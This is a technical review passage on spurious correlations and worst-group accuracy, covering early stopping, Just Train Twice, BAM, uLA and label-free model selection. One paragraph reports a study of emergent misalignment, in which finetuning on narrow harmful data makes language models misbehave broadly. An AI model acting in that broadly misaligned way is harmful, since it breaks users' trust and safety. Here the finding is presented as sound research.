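The learning-order account depends on the spurious feature being much simpler than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, using artificial data in which they could set each feature's complexity. Every input was a string of +1s and −1s, in which one part determined the label and another part agreed with it 90% of the time.

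In one version, each feature was a parity function, the product of all the entries in its part of the string. Parity gets much harder to learn as the number of entries grows, because knowing only some of them doesn't help predict the product. With 4 entries in the spurious part and 10 in the core part, the networks learned the spurious feature in an early burst and the core feature later, much as on Waterbirds.

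The other version used staircase functions, which a network can learn one step at a time. With 7 entries in the spurious part and 14 in the core part, the networks learned both features at once, so no checkpoint relied on the spurious feature alone. Qiu and colleagues then used early checkpoints to identify the minority group with Just Train Twice and with SPARE. They measured the overlap between the inferred and true groups as the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap never reached 0.5, and training more on the inferred group did not improve worst-group accuracy. They got the same results on a set of images they designed to have harder spurious and core features.

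They argue that the popular benchmarks are biased towards very simple spurious features, which makes any method built on early checkpoints look better than it is. A good result on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a dataset where the misleading pattern is subtle. Their experiments also don't support keeping the early checkpoint in such cases, because stopping while the network is learning both features also interrupts its learning of the useful one.

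### CivilComments

Stopping early seems to help on one benchmark, CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues tracked the validation accuracy of every group during standard training on all four datasets, averaging over three runs, and found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell as training went on. Just Train Twice and other methods that use an early model's errors are based on the opposite assumption, that the early model does badly on the worst group and the later model does better.

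The group counts suggest that the network did not come to rely more on identity terms. The converged model does worst on toxic comments that mention an identity. In the training data, comments that mention an identity are more likely to be toxic, so relying more on those mentions should have improved accuracy on this group. The group also isn't the smallest, with 17,784 training comments compared with 12,731 toxic comments without an identity.

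A more likely cause is that only 11% of the training comments are toxic. A network can memorise those comments and still classify most new toxic comments as harmless. LaBonte and colleagues' results from retraining the last layer on held-out comments support this. Worst-group accuracy was 54.7% when they sampled the comments without balancing the classes and 78.4% when they sampled the two classes equally. On CelebA, the same change raised it from 45.4% to 71.1%. Sampling classes equally needs only class labels, so it is worth trying before early stopping on a dataset like CivilComments.

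Their follow-up, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), makes the related point that, across the literature, it is often unclear how much of a method's worst-group accuracy comes from the method and how much from finetuning details such as class balancing and model size.

### What "stop at 10%" would do

A fixed rule such as "keep the checkpoint from 10% of the way through training" requires no group labels. It would have very different results on the four datasets in LaBonte and colleagues' training runs. The last column is an estimate of how the checkpoint would compare with the converged model.

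| Dataset | Full run | Checkpoint at 10% | Weight updates by then | Likely worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 epochs | Epoch 10 | 1,500 | Lower |
| CelebA | 20 epochs | Epoch 2 | 3,300 | Lower |
| CivilComments | 10 epochs | Epoch 1 | 16,800 | Higher |
| MultiNLI | 10 epochs | Epoch 1 | 12,900 | Similar or lower |

The estimate for CivilComments is based on the falling curve, and the one for Waterbirds on the early-stopping results above and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' finding that minority accuracy keeps rising for many epochs. The loss on Waterbirds should be much smaller than 53 points, because by epoch 10 the network has had about forty times as many updates as Sagawa and colleagues' one-epoch model, at three times the learning rate. The estimate for CelebA is less certain. The early-stopping result supports it, but LaBonte and colleagues' learning rate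 was thirty times higher, so their network may be well past its worst point by epoch 2. On MultiNLI, three epochs did as well as twenty, but it is unclear whether one epoch is enough.

So the rule would probably improve worst-group accuracy on one dataset out of four. Without group labels, an engineer can't directly tell whether their dataset is one where the rule would help.

The percentage of training is also an arbitrary unit. The tenth epoch is 10% of a run of 100 epochs but 3% of a run of 300, although the network may be nearly the same in both. LaBonte and colleagues also lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, so a checkpoint at 10% is saved while the updates are still large and would differ from the final model of a run planned to be that short. For reference models, they saved early checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 50% of training and used group labels to choose among them.

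### Larger pretrained models

All of this evidence comes from artificial data or from networks that are small by current standards. Direct tests on large pretrained vision or language models are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest studies either examine spurious correlations without varying the checkpoint or vary the checkpoint to solve a different problem.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trains Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data where a spurious pattern holds in 10% or 90% of the examples. In one instruction-following task where the pattern held in 90% of examples, average accuracy was 32.9% with supervised finetuning, and 37.1% and 39.9% with two preference-learning methods. These results compare training methods and strengths of correlation, so they don't show whether an earlier checkpoint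 would have done better.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a few epochs of finetuning are enough, because a pretrained model starts close to its target and errors accumulate as training continues. But engineers cannot compute the theory's optimal stopping time, and a model can be close to its target overall and still fail on a small group.

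*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares checkpoints of language models to study emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly. When the data concerned code security, the misalignment appeared on average 93% of the way through training, and stopping earlier avoided it in 71% of cases while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the task. When the data was reckless medical advice, the misalignment appeared 39% of the way through, and no checkpoint avoided it while keeping that much performance. Early stopping worked when the model learned the task before the unwanted behaviour, but with a simple spurious feature like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the model learns the unwanted behaviour first.

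## Just Train Twice and rules for stopping without group labels

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses an early model only to find training examples, so the model's poor performance on minority groups is useful. But the early model's training has to stop at the right epoch, and Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose it. Several later papers try to choose the epoch without group labels, mostly by using accuracy on each class.

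### The method and its results

JTT begins with *T* epochs of standard training. The training examples that the resulting model misclassifies form the error set *E*. A second model then trains on a loss that counts those examples *λ* times:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

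Here *n* is the number of training examples and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*) is the loss on example *i*. In practice, the second training set contains *λ* copies of each example in *E* and one copy of every other example.

The error set stays fixed during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

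The next table gives the settings they chose and the worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | *T* | *λ* | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT closed 48% of the gap between standard training and group DRO on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments, with the other two datasets in between. It lowered average accuracy by about four points.

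Sixty epochs was still early for the first model on Waterbirds because it learned slowly. Its learning rate was 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate Liu and colleagues chose for standard training, and it had a very strong penalty on large weights. The right *T* depends on such settings as well as on the dataset.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the training group labels afterwards to check how well the error set captured the worst group, the one where standard training does worst.

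| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set | Part of the group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The error set contains most of the worst group but consists mainly of images from other groups. On Waterbirds, the paper's figures imply an error set of about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and a few landbirds on land. More than half are waterbirds on water, a majority group, while nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water are missing from the set. On CelebA, about three quarters of the images in the error set show blond women, also a majority group.

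Liu and colleagues suggest that these majority groups appear because their classes are rare. Including them helps, since removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the set for a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. Upweighting exactly the true minority groups gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. Upweighting the error set therefore corrects for rare classes as well as rare groups.

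On CivilComments, Just Train Twice seems to do little more than balance the labels. Every toxic group is about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and every harmless group is less than a tenth as common. Since 11% of the training comments are toxic, toxic comments would be about 8.8 times as common in an error set that contained nothing else. The first model must have called nearly every comment harmless, and counting its errors six times raises the toxic share to roughly 43%. This fits with Liu and colleagues' observation that simple label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset.

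### Why JTT still needs group labels

If *T* is too small, the first model misclassifies many majority examples. If *T* is too large, the model has memorised many minority examples and no longer misclassifies them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for *T* between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. A later variant, which continues training the first model instead of starting again, reached 82.2% with *T* = 80 but only 68.9% with *T* = 120, which is lower than standard training achieved.

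Liu and colleagues chose *T* and *λ* by the final model's worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, ten points below standard training, even though the validation set was balanced. This is probably because their average weights each group by its share of the training data. Applying those weights to their group accuracies for standard training gives the reported average of 97.3%, while using the validation proportions gives about 86%.

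They also tried labelling less validation data:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

One twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is 60 images, with about 7 waterbirds on land, so the drop is unsurprising. Performance held up on CelebA even though the reduced set had only about 9 blond men, possibly because Liu and colleagues tried only two values of *T* there, 1 and 2. On Waterbirds they tried only 40, 50 and 60. Someone starting on a new dataset would not know which narrow range to search.

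### Selecting by average accuracy in Just Mix Once

*Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022) keeps JTT's first stage but, instead of copying misclassified examples, trains the second model on blends of a misclassified example and a correctly classified one from the same class. There is then no *λ* to choose, which removes one way that selecting models by average accuracy can favour a weak intervention.

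In an appendix, they chose the second model by average accuracy on Waterbirds, which they call CUB after the source of its bird photographs. They describe the result as about 5% worse than JTT with group labels, which is a relative figure. Worst-group accuracy was 3.9 points lower than JTT's when the first model was stopped at epoch 40 and 4.5 points lower when it was stopped at epoch 60. At epoch 20, their method was 5.4 points ahead because JTT did badly.

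A comparison of both selection rules on their own method shows how much the stopping epoch still matters:

| First model stopped at epoch | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.7% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 72.7% | 84.4% |
| 50 | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 81.3% |

Average accuracy was highest when the first model was stopped at epoch 50, so an engineer who also used average accuracy to choose the stopping epoch would have reached 82.6%, about five points below the best result with labels. This is encouraging, but Giannone and colleagues call the result preliminary, tested only on Waterbirds, and took most of their other settings from JTT.

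### BAM and the difference between classes

*Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) proposes a method called BAM and a stopping rule that needs only class labels. BAM tries to make the first model rely even more on the spurious feature. During the first stage, it adds a separate set of trainable numbers for each training example to the network's output. These numbers can fit the hard examples, so the network itself needs to learn less from them. BAM then removes the numbers, identifies the examples the network misclassifies, and continues training the same network with those examples upweighted.

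The rule is to stop the second stage where the classes have the most similar validation accuracies. With *C* classes, it minimises the average difference over all pairs:

$$\text{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le C} \big|\text{Acc}(i) - \text{Acc}(j)\big|$$

A class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. If all group accuracies lie within, say, three points of each other, so do the class accuracies. A small class difference is therefore necessary for the groups to be close, but it isn't sufficient. A model that guesses at random between two classes also has a class difference near zero.

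Li and colleagues applied the rule to both BAM and JTT:

| Dataset | JTT, group labels | JTT, class difference | BAM, group labels | BAM, class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.8% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.5% | 80.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 66.5% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 77.7% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The rule never lost more than 3.4 points. On CelebA, it was a large improvement over selecting by average accuracy, which had given JTT only 40.6%.

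On Waterbirds, the class difference fluctuated after the first 30 epochs, when the model was no longer learning anything useful, so Li and colleagues ignored checkpoints where the difference had jumped by more than ten points.

An alternative to such a rule is to label the groups in a small part of the validation set. On Waterbirds, BAM reached 86.2% with group labels on 5% of the validation set and 89.1% with labels on 20%. Using the class difference on the full validation set, without group labels, also gave 89.1%. But this validation set is balanced, which favours the class difference because the minority group counts for half of each class's accuracy.

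### When class accuracy tracks group accuracy

The table compares two pairs of models on a hypothetical validation set with two classes of 1,000 images each. In each class, 100 images belong to a minority group.

| Model | Class 1, majority / minority | Class 2, majority / minority | Average | Class accuracies | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% / 50% | 98% / 98% | 94.3% | 90.5% and 98.0% | 50% |
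| Q | 94% / 85% | 94% / 94% | 93.6% | 93.1% and 94.0% | 85% |
| R | 98% / 40% | 98% / 40% | 92.2% | 92.2% and 92.2% | 40% |
| S | 92% / 80% | 92% / 80% | 90.8% | 90.8% and 90.8% | 80% |

Model P neglects a minority in only one class, which lowers that class's accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy would select P over Q, but choosing by either the accuracy difference between classes or the accuracy on the worse class would select Q, the better model.

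Model R performs equally poorly on the minority group in both classes. R and S both have a class difference of zero, so the rule can't distinguish between them. Worst-class accuracy selects R because, when both classes are equally accurate, it equals average accuracy, which is higher for R. On a validation set with evenly split groups, R would have 69% accuracy on each class and S 86%, so worst-class accuracy would select S, but the class difference would still be zero for both models.

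More generally, if a class has accuracy *c* and its minority makes up a share *m* of it, the accuracy on that minority can be as low as

$$\frac{c - (1-m)}{m}$$

or zero if this is negative. With a minority share of 5%, as in the Waterbirds training set, a model can have 95% accuracy on both classes and misclassify every minority image. With an even split, 95% on a class guarantees at least 90% on each of its groups.

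CelebA is closer to the first pair. Blond men make up only about 6% of the blond class, so they barely affect the class's accuracy. But after standard training, the network also does worse on blond women (89.1%) than on either non-blond group (at least 95.1%). Making the network predict "blond" more readily should help both blond groups, and the class accuracies reflect this.

Real networks may also be less symmetrical than R and S. Li and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with equal classes and small minority groups in both, and report that worst-group accuracy still rose as the class difference fell. But they examined each training run separately, so they didn't test whether the rule can be used to choose between a weak intervention and a strong one, where selecting by average accuracy leads to the wrong choice.

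### Worst-class accuracy on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind SPARE, ran a much larger test with 20 training methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. They computed various validation scores throughout each model's training and selected the checkpoint where each score was best. They then compared the selected checkpoints' worst-group test accuracy with that of the best checkpoint in hindsight.

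The table gives the average loss in points for the four familiar benchmarks and five others. CheXpert and CXRMultisite contain chest X-rays, MIMICNotes contains hospital notes, MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, and NICO++ contains images of 60 kinds of object. The second column gives the difference between the largest and smallest classes' shares of the training data.

| Dataset | Class imbalance | Worst-class accuracy | Class difference | Average accuracy |
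|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 80 points | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 points | 0.1 | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 70 points | 5.0 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 points | 3.2 | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 54 points | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| CXRMultisite | 97 points | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| MetaShift | 13 points | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 points | 1.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| NICO++ | 3 points | 5.3 | 27.2 | 7.1 |
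| Mean of all 12 | | 2.4 | 5.5 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of the 14 scores tested. Its advantage over average accuracy comes mostly from datasets with very unequal class sizes. It saved an average of 13.7 points on the six most imbalanced datasets and 1.9 on the other six. This suggests that it mainly avoids models that do poorly on a rare class, which helps minority groups when they belong to that class.

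CXRMultisite is the exception among the imbalanced datasets, and it resembles models R and S. The task is to detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature is the hospital. About 90% of the pneumonia images come from one hospital and about 90% of the healthy ones from another, so each class has a minority of around 10%. Stopping on worst-class accuracy lost more here than on any other dataset and beat stopping on average accuracy by only 1.3 points.

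The class difference failed badly on NICO++, plausibly because a poorly trained model can be almost equally bad at all 60 classes and so have a small class difference. Such a model would still score low on worst-class accuracy. Without NICO++, the average loss for the class difference would be 3.5 points.

### Choosing hyperparameters as well as checkpoints

These losses are for choosing a checkpoint within a run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters, and report that the average loss over all methods was less than two points, though some methods lost much more. The next table compares worst-group accuracies with and without group labels in the validation set. Class reweighting here means giving examples from rare classes more weight.

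| Method | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, worst class | CivilComments, group labels | CivilComments, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.6% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| JTT | 66.0% | 48.3% | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Class reweighting | 81.5% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 59.3% |

Standard training lost nothing, but JTT lost 18 points on CelebA and 13 on CivilComments, which put it below standard training on both. Over all 12 datasets, JTT without group labels averaged 60.1% and standard training averaged 59.9%.

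Class reweighting lost 12 points on CelebA and 11 on CivilComments. After a method makes accuracy roughly equal across classes, it is still less accurate on blond men than on blond women. Raising accuracy on blond men further may cause more errors on non-blond people, which would lower worst-class accuracy.

JTT's 48.3% on CelebA is also far below the 75.4% that Li and colleagues got with the class difference. The rules differ, but the search ranges probably matter more. Li and colleagues tried only one or two epochs for the first stage and used a learning rate of 0.00001, as Liu and colleagues had done after tuning with group labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues drew the length of the first stage at random from 20% to 80% of the run, which meant at least 2.4 epochs on CelebA. Their learning rates were 10 to 1,000 times higher. Even with group labels for validation, their JTT reached only 66.0%.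 Much of the apparent success of label-free stopping on CelebA may therefore come from earlier use of group labels to narrow the search.

Published comparisons can hide such use of labels. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) select models for their method by worst-class accuracy and reach 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. They compare it with other methods that supposedly use no group labels, including LfF at 78.0% and 77.2%. These match the LfF figures that Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning on worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues tuned on average accuracy instead, LfF reached only 44.1% on Waterbirds.

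## Using an early-stopped model to divide the validation set

Class accuracies can't separate models R and S from the previous section, because each does equally badly on the minority in both classes. A score that separates them has to measure accuracy on subsets of each class. If an early checkpoint misclassifies most of the minority images in a class and few of the others, model R should get roughly 40% of the misclassified images right and model S roughly 80%. These images are the error set from Just Train Twice, but taken from validation data and used to compare finished models rather than to choose examples for training.

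### A reference model trained for one epoch

Bardenhagen and colleagues test this idea most directly. They train a reference model for exactly one epoch under several hyperparameter settings and keep the version with the highest average validation accuracy. The reference should use the spurious feature, and average accuracy favours models that do. After one epoch, a network has had little time to learn about birds, so the version with the highest average should be the one that has learned the most about backgrounds.

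Examples that the reference model misclassifies then count as minority and the rest as majority, in both the training and validation sets. The candidate models train on these inferred groups using either group DRO or importance weighting, which gives more weight to examples from the smaller group.

To choose among the candidates, which differ in their hyperparameters and stopping times, Bardenhagen and colleagues compute each one's accuracy on the two parts of the validation set and take the lower figure. They repeat this with *M* reference models and average the results:

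$$\text{Criterion}(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min\big(\text{Acc}(f; E_m),\ \text{Acc}(f; R_m)\big)$$

Here *E<sub>m</sub>* contains the validation examples that reference *m* gets wrong and *R<sub>m</sub>* those it gets right. An image that every reference misclassifies affects the minority part each time, while an image that one reference gets wrong by chance affects it only once. Bardenhagen and colleagues compared one, two and four references on five datasets and found that more references made the choice of stopping time more reliable.

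They also compared their inferred training groups with those from Just Train Twice. Tuning with group labels helped Just Train Twice find more of the minority examples, but about the same share of its error set belonged to the minority.

### Results beside methods with group labels

*Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations*, the workshop paper on this procedure, claims that the procedure recovers the worst-group accuracy of methods that use true group labels. The next table shows its results beside others listed in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, including those for uLA, the method that paper proposes.

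| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Logit correction | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | None | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| Standard training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |

On CelebA, the claim is fair if the comparison is with Just Train Twice, which the procedure trails by only two points, but it trails group DRO by ten. On Waterbirds, it trails Just Train Twice by 7.5 points and group DRO by 13. It also scores below standard training with group-label selection, for which Bardenhagen and colleagues report 86.7%.

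The selected model probably did poorly on Waterbirds because it had changed little from a standard one. Its average accuracy was 97.5%, about the same as standard training (97.3%), while Just Train Twice lost nearly four points of average accuracy but did better on the worst group. On CelebA, the selected model's average fell to 88.0%, the same as for Just Train Twice.

The balanced validation set may be part of the problem. Choosing the reference by average accuracy favours a model that relies on the background only if the background predicts the class in the validation data. In the Waterbirds validation set it doesn't, so unless Bardenhagen and colleagues reweighted the images, they would have tended to choose the model that relied on the background least. That model would have been a worse reference, even though the same balance helps average accuracy choose a good final model.

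A fixed stopping time is another risk. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, measured the effect of stopping time on methods that infer groups from a first model's errors. On Waterbirds, one such method reached 79% worst-group accuracy when the first model stopped at the best time and 68% when it trained for longer. Their method avoids this problem by inferring the groups from networks trained to convergence.

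### uLA and its validation score

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues) uses a different way to limit what the reference can learn. Its method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), starts with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from images without class labels. Here, the network learns to recognise that two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, come from the same original. uLA then freezes the network and trains a single linear layer on top of it to predict the class, and this linear classifier is the reference. For Waterbirds, the paper skips the first step and uses a network already trained on ImageNet.

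The final model starts from the same pretrained network. During its training, uLA adds a term to the output for each class *y*:

$$h_y(x) + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid b)$$

Here *h<sub>y</sub>*(*x*) is the network's own output, *b* is the class the reference predicts for the image, *p̂*(*y* | *b*) estimates from the training set how often the true class is *y* when the reference predicts *b*, and *η* sets the strength of the adjustment.

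Suppose the reference predicted "waterbird" for every image with water in it and "landbird" for the rest. In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the images on land show landbirds, so with *η* = 1 the added term would raise the "landbird" logit by 4.1 relative to the "waterbird" logit for all of them. Because the term already supplies the information in the background, the network has to learn whatever else distinguishes the classes. At test time the term is dropped, so the predictions depend only on what the network learned.

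The reference also supplies the validation score. Each validation example goes into a cell according to its true class *y* and the reference's prediction *b*. With *C* classes there are *C*² cells, and the score is the mean accuracy over them:

$$\text{Score}(f) = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{b=1}^{C} \text{Acc}(f; S_{y,b})$$

where *S<sub>y,b</sub>* is the set of examples in a cell. The alternative is to take the minimum over the cells, which Tsirigotis and colleagues found better for tasks with few classes. They used the minimum on Waterbirds and CelebA, where there are four cells, and the mean on tasks with more classes. With ten classes there are 100 cells, and the minimum would often depend on a handful of images.

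They computed the score after every epoch to choose a checkpoint, and also used it to choose among 64 random hyperparameter settings, or 128 on Waterbirds. The selected models reached 86.1 ± 1.5% on Waterbirds and 86.5 ± 3.7% on CelebA. Logit correction, the most similar method with group labels, makes the same kind of adjustment but trains its biased model alongside the final one. It was 4.4 points better on Waterbirds and 1.6 points better on CelebA.

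uLA is also 7.6 points ahead of Bardenhagen and colleagues' procedure on both datasets, but this doesn't show that its score selects better models. The two methods differ in their training as well as in their references. MaskTune, which involves no validation at all, did as well as uLA on Waterbirds, so the CelebA result is the more informative one.

The selected settings are better evidence for the score. Selection by average accuracy tends to favor the weakest intervention available, but selection by uLA's score led to the largest available *η* on both datasets, 3.0 on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. The smallest *η* in both searches was 1.0, so neither included standard training (*η* = 0).

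Tsirigotis and colleagues also used the score to choose how long to train the reference. The shortest option scored best on both Waterbirds and CelebA, although they present self-supervised pretraining as a way to avoid early stopping. On Waterbirds, the shortest option was 50 steps, about two thirds of an epoch, and the longest was 5,000. On CelebA, the shortest was 10 epochs.

One check in the uLA paper did require group labels. Before running uLA, the researchers tested whether the pretrained features still contained the spurious feature, since some alterations used in pretraining, such as changing an image's colours, could remove it.

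### Scoring two models with a reference

The 100 validation waterbirds from the first section show how dividing the validation set changes which model is chosen. Model A correctly classifies 95% of the birds on water and 40% of those on land, while model B correctly classifies 90% and 80%. Choosing by average accuracy selects A. The table gives the expected accuracies under three references, assuming that A and B are each as accurate on the images the reference misclassifies as on the rest of their group.

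| Reference misclassifies | Part of the validation set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 on land, 4 of 90 on water | Misclassified (12 images) | 58% | 83% |
| | Correctly classified (88 images) | 94% | 90% |
| 1 of 10 on land, 1 of 90 on water | Misclassified (2 images) | 68% | 85% |
| | Correctly classified (98 images) | 90% | 89% |
| None | All 100 images | 89.5% | 89.0% |

With the first reference, both versions of the score select model B. The minimum is 58% for A and 83% for B, and the mean is 76% for A and 87% for B. The misclassified part has only 12 images, but the models differ enough that B would score higher on it about nine times in ten.

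The second reference puts the models in the right order on average, but a cell with two images is too small to use. A model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on it. B would score higher 45% of the time, the two would tie 43% of the time, and A would score higher 12% of the time. An engineer may do better to ignore such a cell. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that, in simulations with small samples, tuning by the worst group's loss was so noisy that tuning by the overall loss was often more reliable.

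Even the first reference can't separate models with similar scores. Model C, with 95% accuracy on water and 76% on land, would score 82% on the 12 images, one point behind B, but a single image changes the score by eight points.

### When the reference makes too few mistakes

The last row of the table shows the failure that Tsirigotis and colleagues identify. A reference model that fits everything makes almost no errors, so nearly all the validation examples fall into the cells where it is right. The score then reduces to ordinary accuracy and selects model A.

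An ordinary supervised network can memorise its training set. If it does, it will still make mistakes on new images, but they will be fewer and less informative about the spurious feature. A linear layer on frozen features has much less capacity to memorise.

Tsirigotis and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference on corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The spurious feature is visual noise, with each class having its own type of noise in 99% of the training images. They ran two hyperparameter searches over the same range of settings, one with each kind of reference. For every run, they recorded the best validation score and the selected checkpoint's test accuracy averaged over the groups.

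| Reference | Correlation between score and test accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.690 | 0.588 to 0.770 |
| Self-supervised network with a linear layer | 0.819 | 0.721 to 0.885 |

The score accounts for a little under half of the variation in test accuracy with the supervised reference and about two thirds with the self-supervised one. The intervals overlap slightly. Judging by their widths, the first search had about 130 runs and the second about 67, which would make the difference only just significant at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.045).

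The correlation also covers every run, including bad ones that would rank low under any score, but selection depends on the order of the best candidates. Tsirigotis and colleagues report that the self-supervised reference kept its advantage among the highest-scoring runs, where the score still tracked test accuracy.

uLA's search has a related weakness. It tunes how long the reference trains, so it scores different candidates on different divisions of the validation set. In the example above, model A scores 58% with a useful reference but 89.5% with one that makes no mistakes, which beats model B's 83% with the useful reference. The search could therefore select a candidate because its reference is uninformative. The short reference training times it chose on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that this didn't happen there. Bardenhagen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the references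 first and scoring every candidate with the same ones.

### How many of the errors are minority examples

A reference can also make plenty of mistakes on the wrong examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how many of its errors will come from the minority. Suppose the spurious feature points to the right class in a share *ρ* of the examples, and the reference follows the spurious feature except in a share *ε* of cases. It then misclassifies a share *ε* of the majority and 1 − *ε* of the minority, so the minority's share of its errors is

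$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

They work this out for *ρ* = 95% and *ε* = 2%, which gives 72%. The share falls quickly as the reference gets less consistent, unless the validation set is balanced:

| Reference departs from the spurious feature | Minority share of errors, 5% minority | Minority share of errors, even split |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 72% | 98% |
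| 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
| 10% of the time | 32% | 90% |

All six figures are above the one in nine needed to choose model B over model A, but two are below the five in nine needed to choose B over C. On a validation set with the training proportions, a reference that departs from the background 5% of the time would select the wrong model. A much cruder reference would be enough on the actual Waterbirds validation set, so good results there are less impressive.

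The formula also assumes that the reference predicts only the spurious feature. This is nearly true for some of Tsirigotis and colleagues' datasets. On coloured digits, a linear classifier on their pretrained features had 98.9% accuracy on data with the usual colours and 27.0% when every combination of digit and colour was equally common. On CelebA, the corresponding accuracies were 94.0% and 75.4%, so that classifier depended much less on gender. Many of its errors presumably have other causes, as in Just Train Twice's error set for CelebA.

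### Errors that the reference and the candidates share

The worked example assumed that, within a group, a candidate's errors are independent of the reference's errors. In symbols,

$$\Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid g,\, r\big) = \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big)$$

where *g* is the true group and *r* records whether the reference classified the example correctly. Research on fairness with missing group labels often relies on this kind of assumption, as *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) notes before proposing a method that does without it.

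If the assumption holds, a reference doesn't have to identify the whole minority. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) proves that if at least 1 − *p* of the examples assigned to each group belong there, the measured gap between two groups is within 2*p* of the true gap. The number of missed members doesn't affect this bound, because they are no easier or harder for the model than the members that were identified. This favors the references of Bardenhagen and colleagues, which missed more of the minority than references tuned with group labels but were about as precise. But the guarantee is weak at realistic precision. In the worked example, 8 of the 12 misclassified waterbirds stand on land, so *p* is one third and the bound allows an error of 67 points. Missed examples also leave the cell smaller, which makes the score noisier.

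The same paper suggests that independence is plausible when the model that infers the groups was trained on a separate dataset. But an early-stopped reference is trained on the same images and classes as the candidates. In uLA, the final model also starts from the same pretrained network as the reference.

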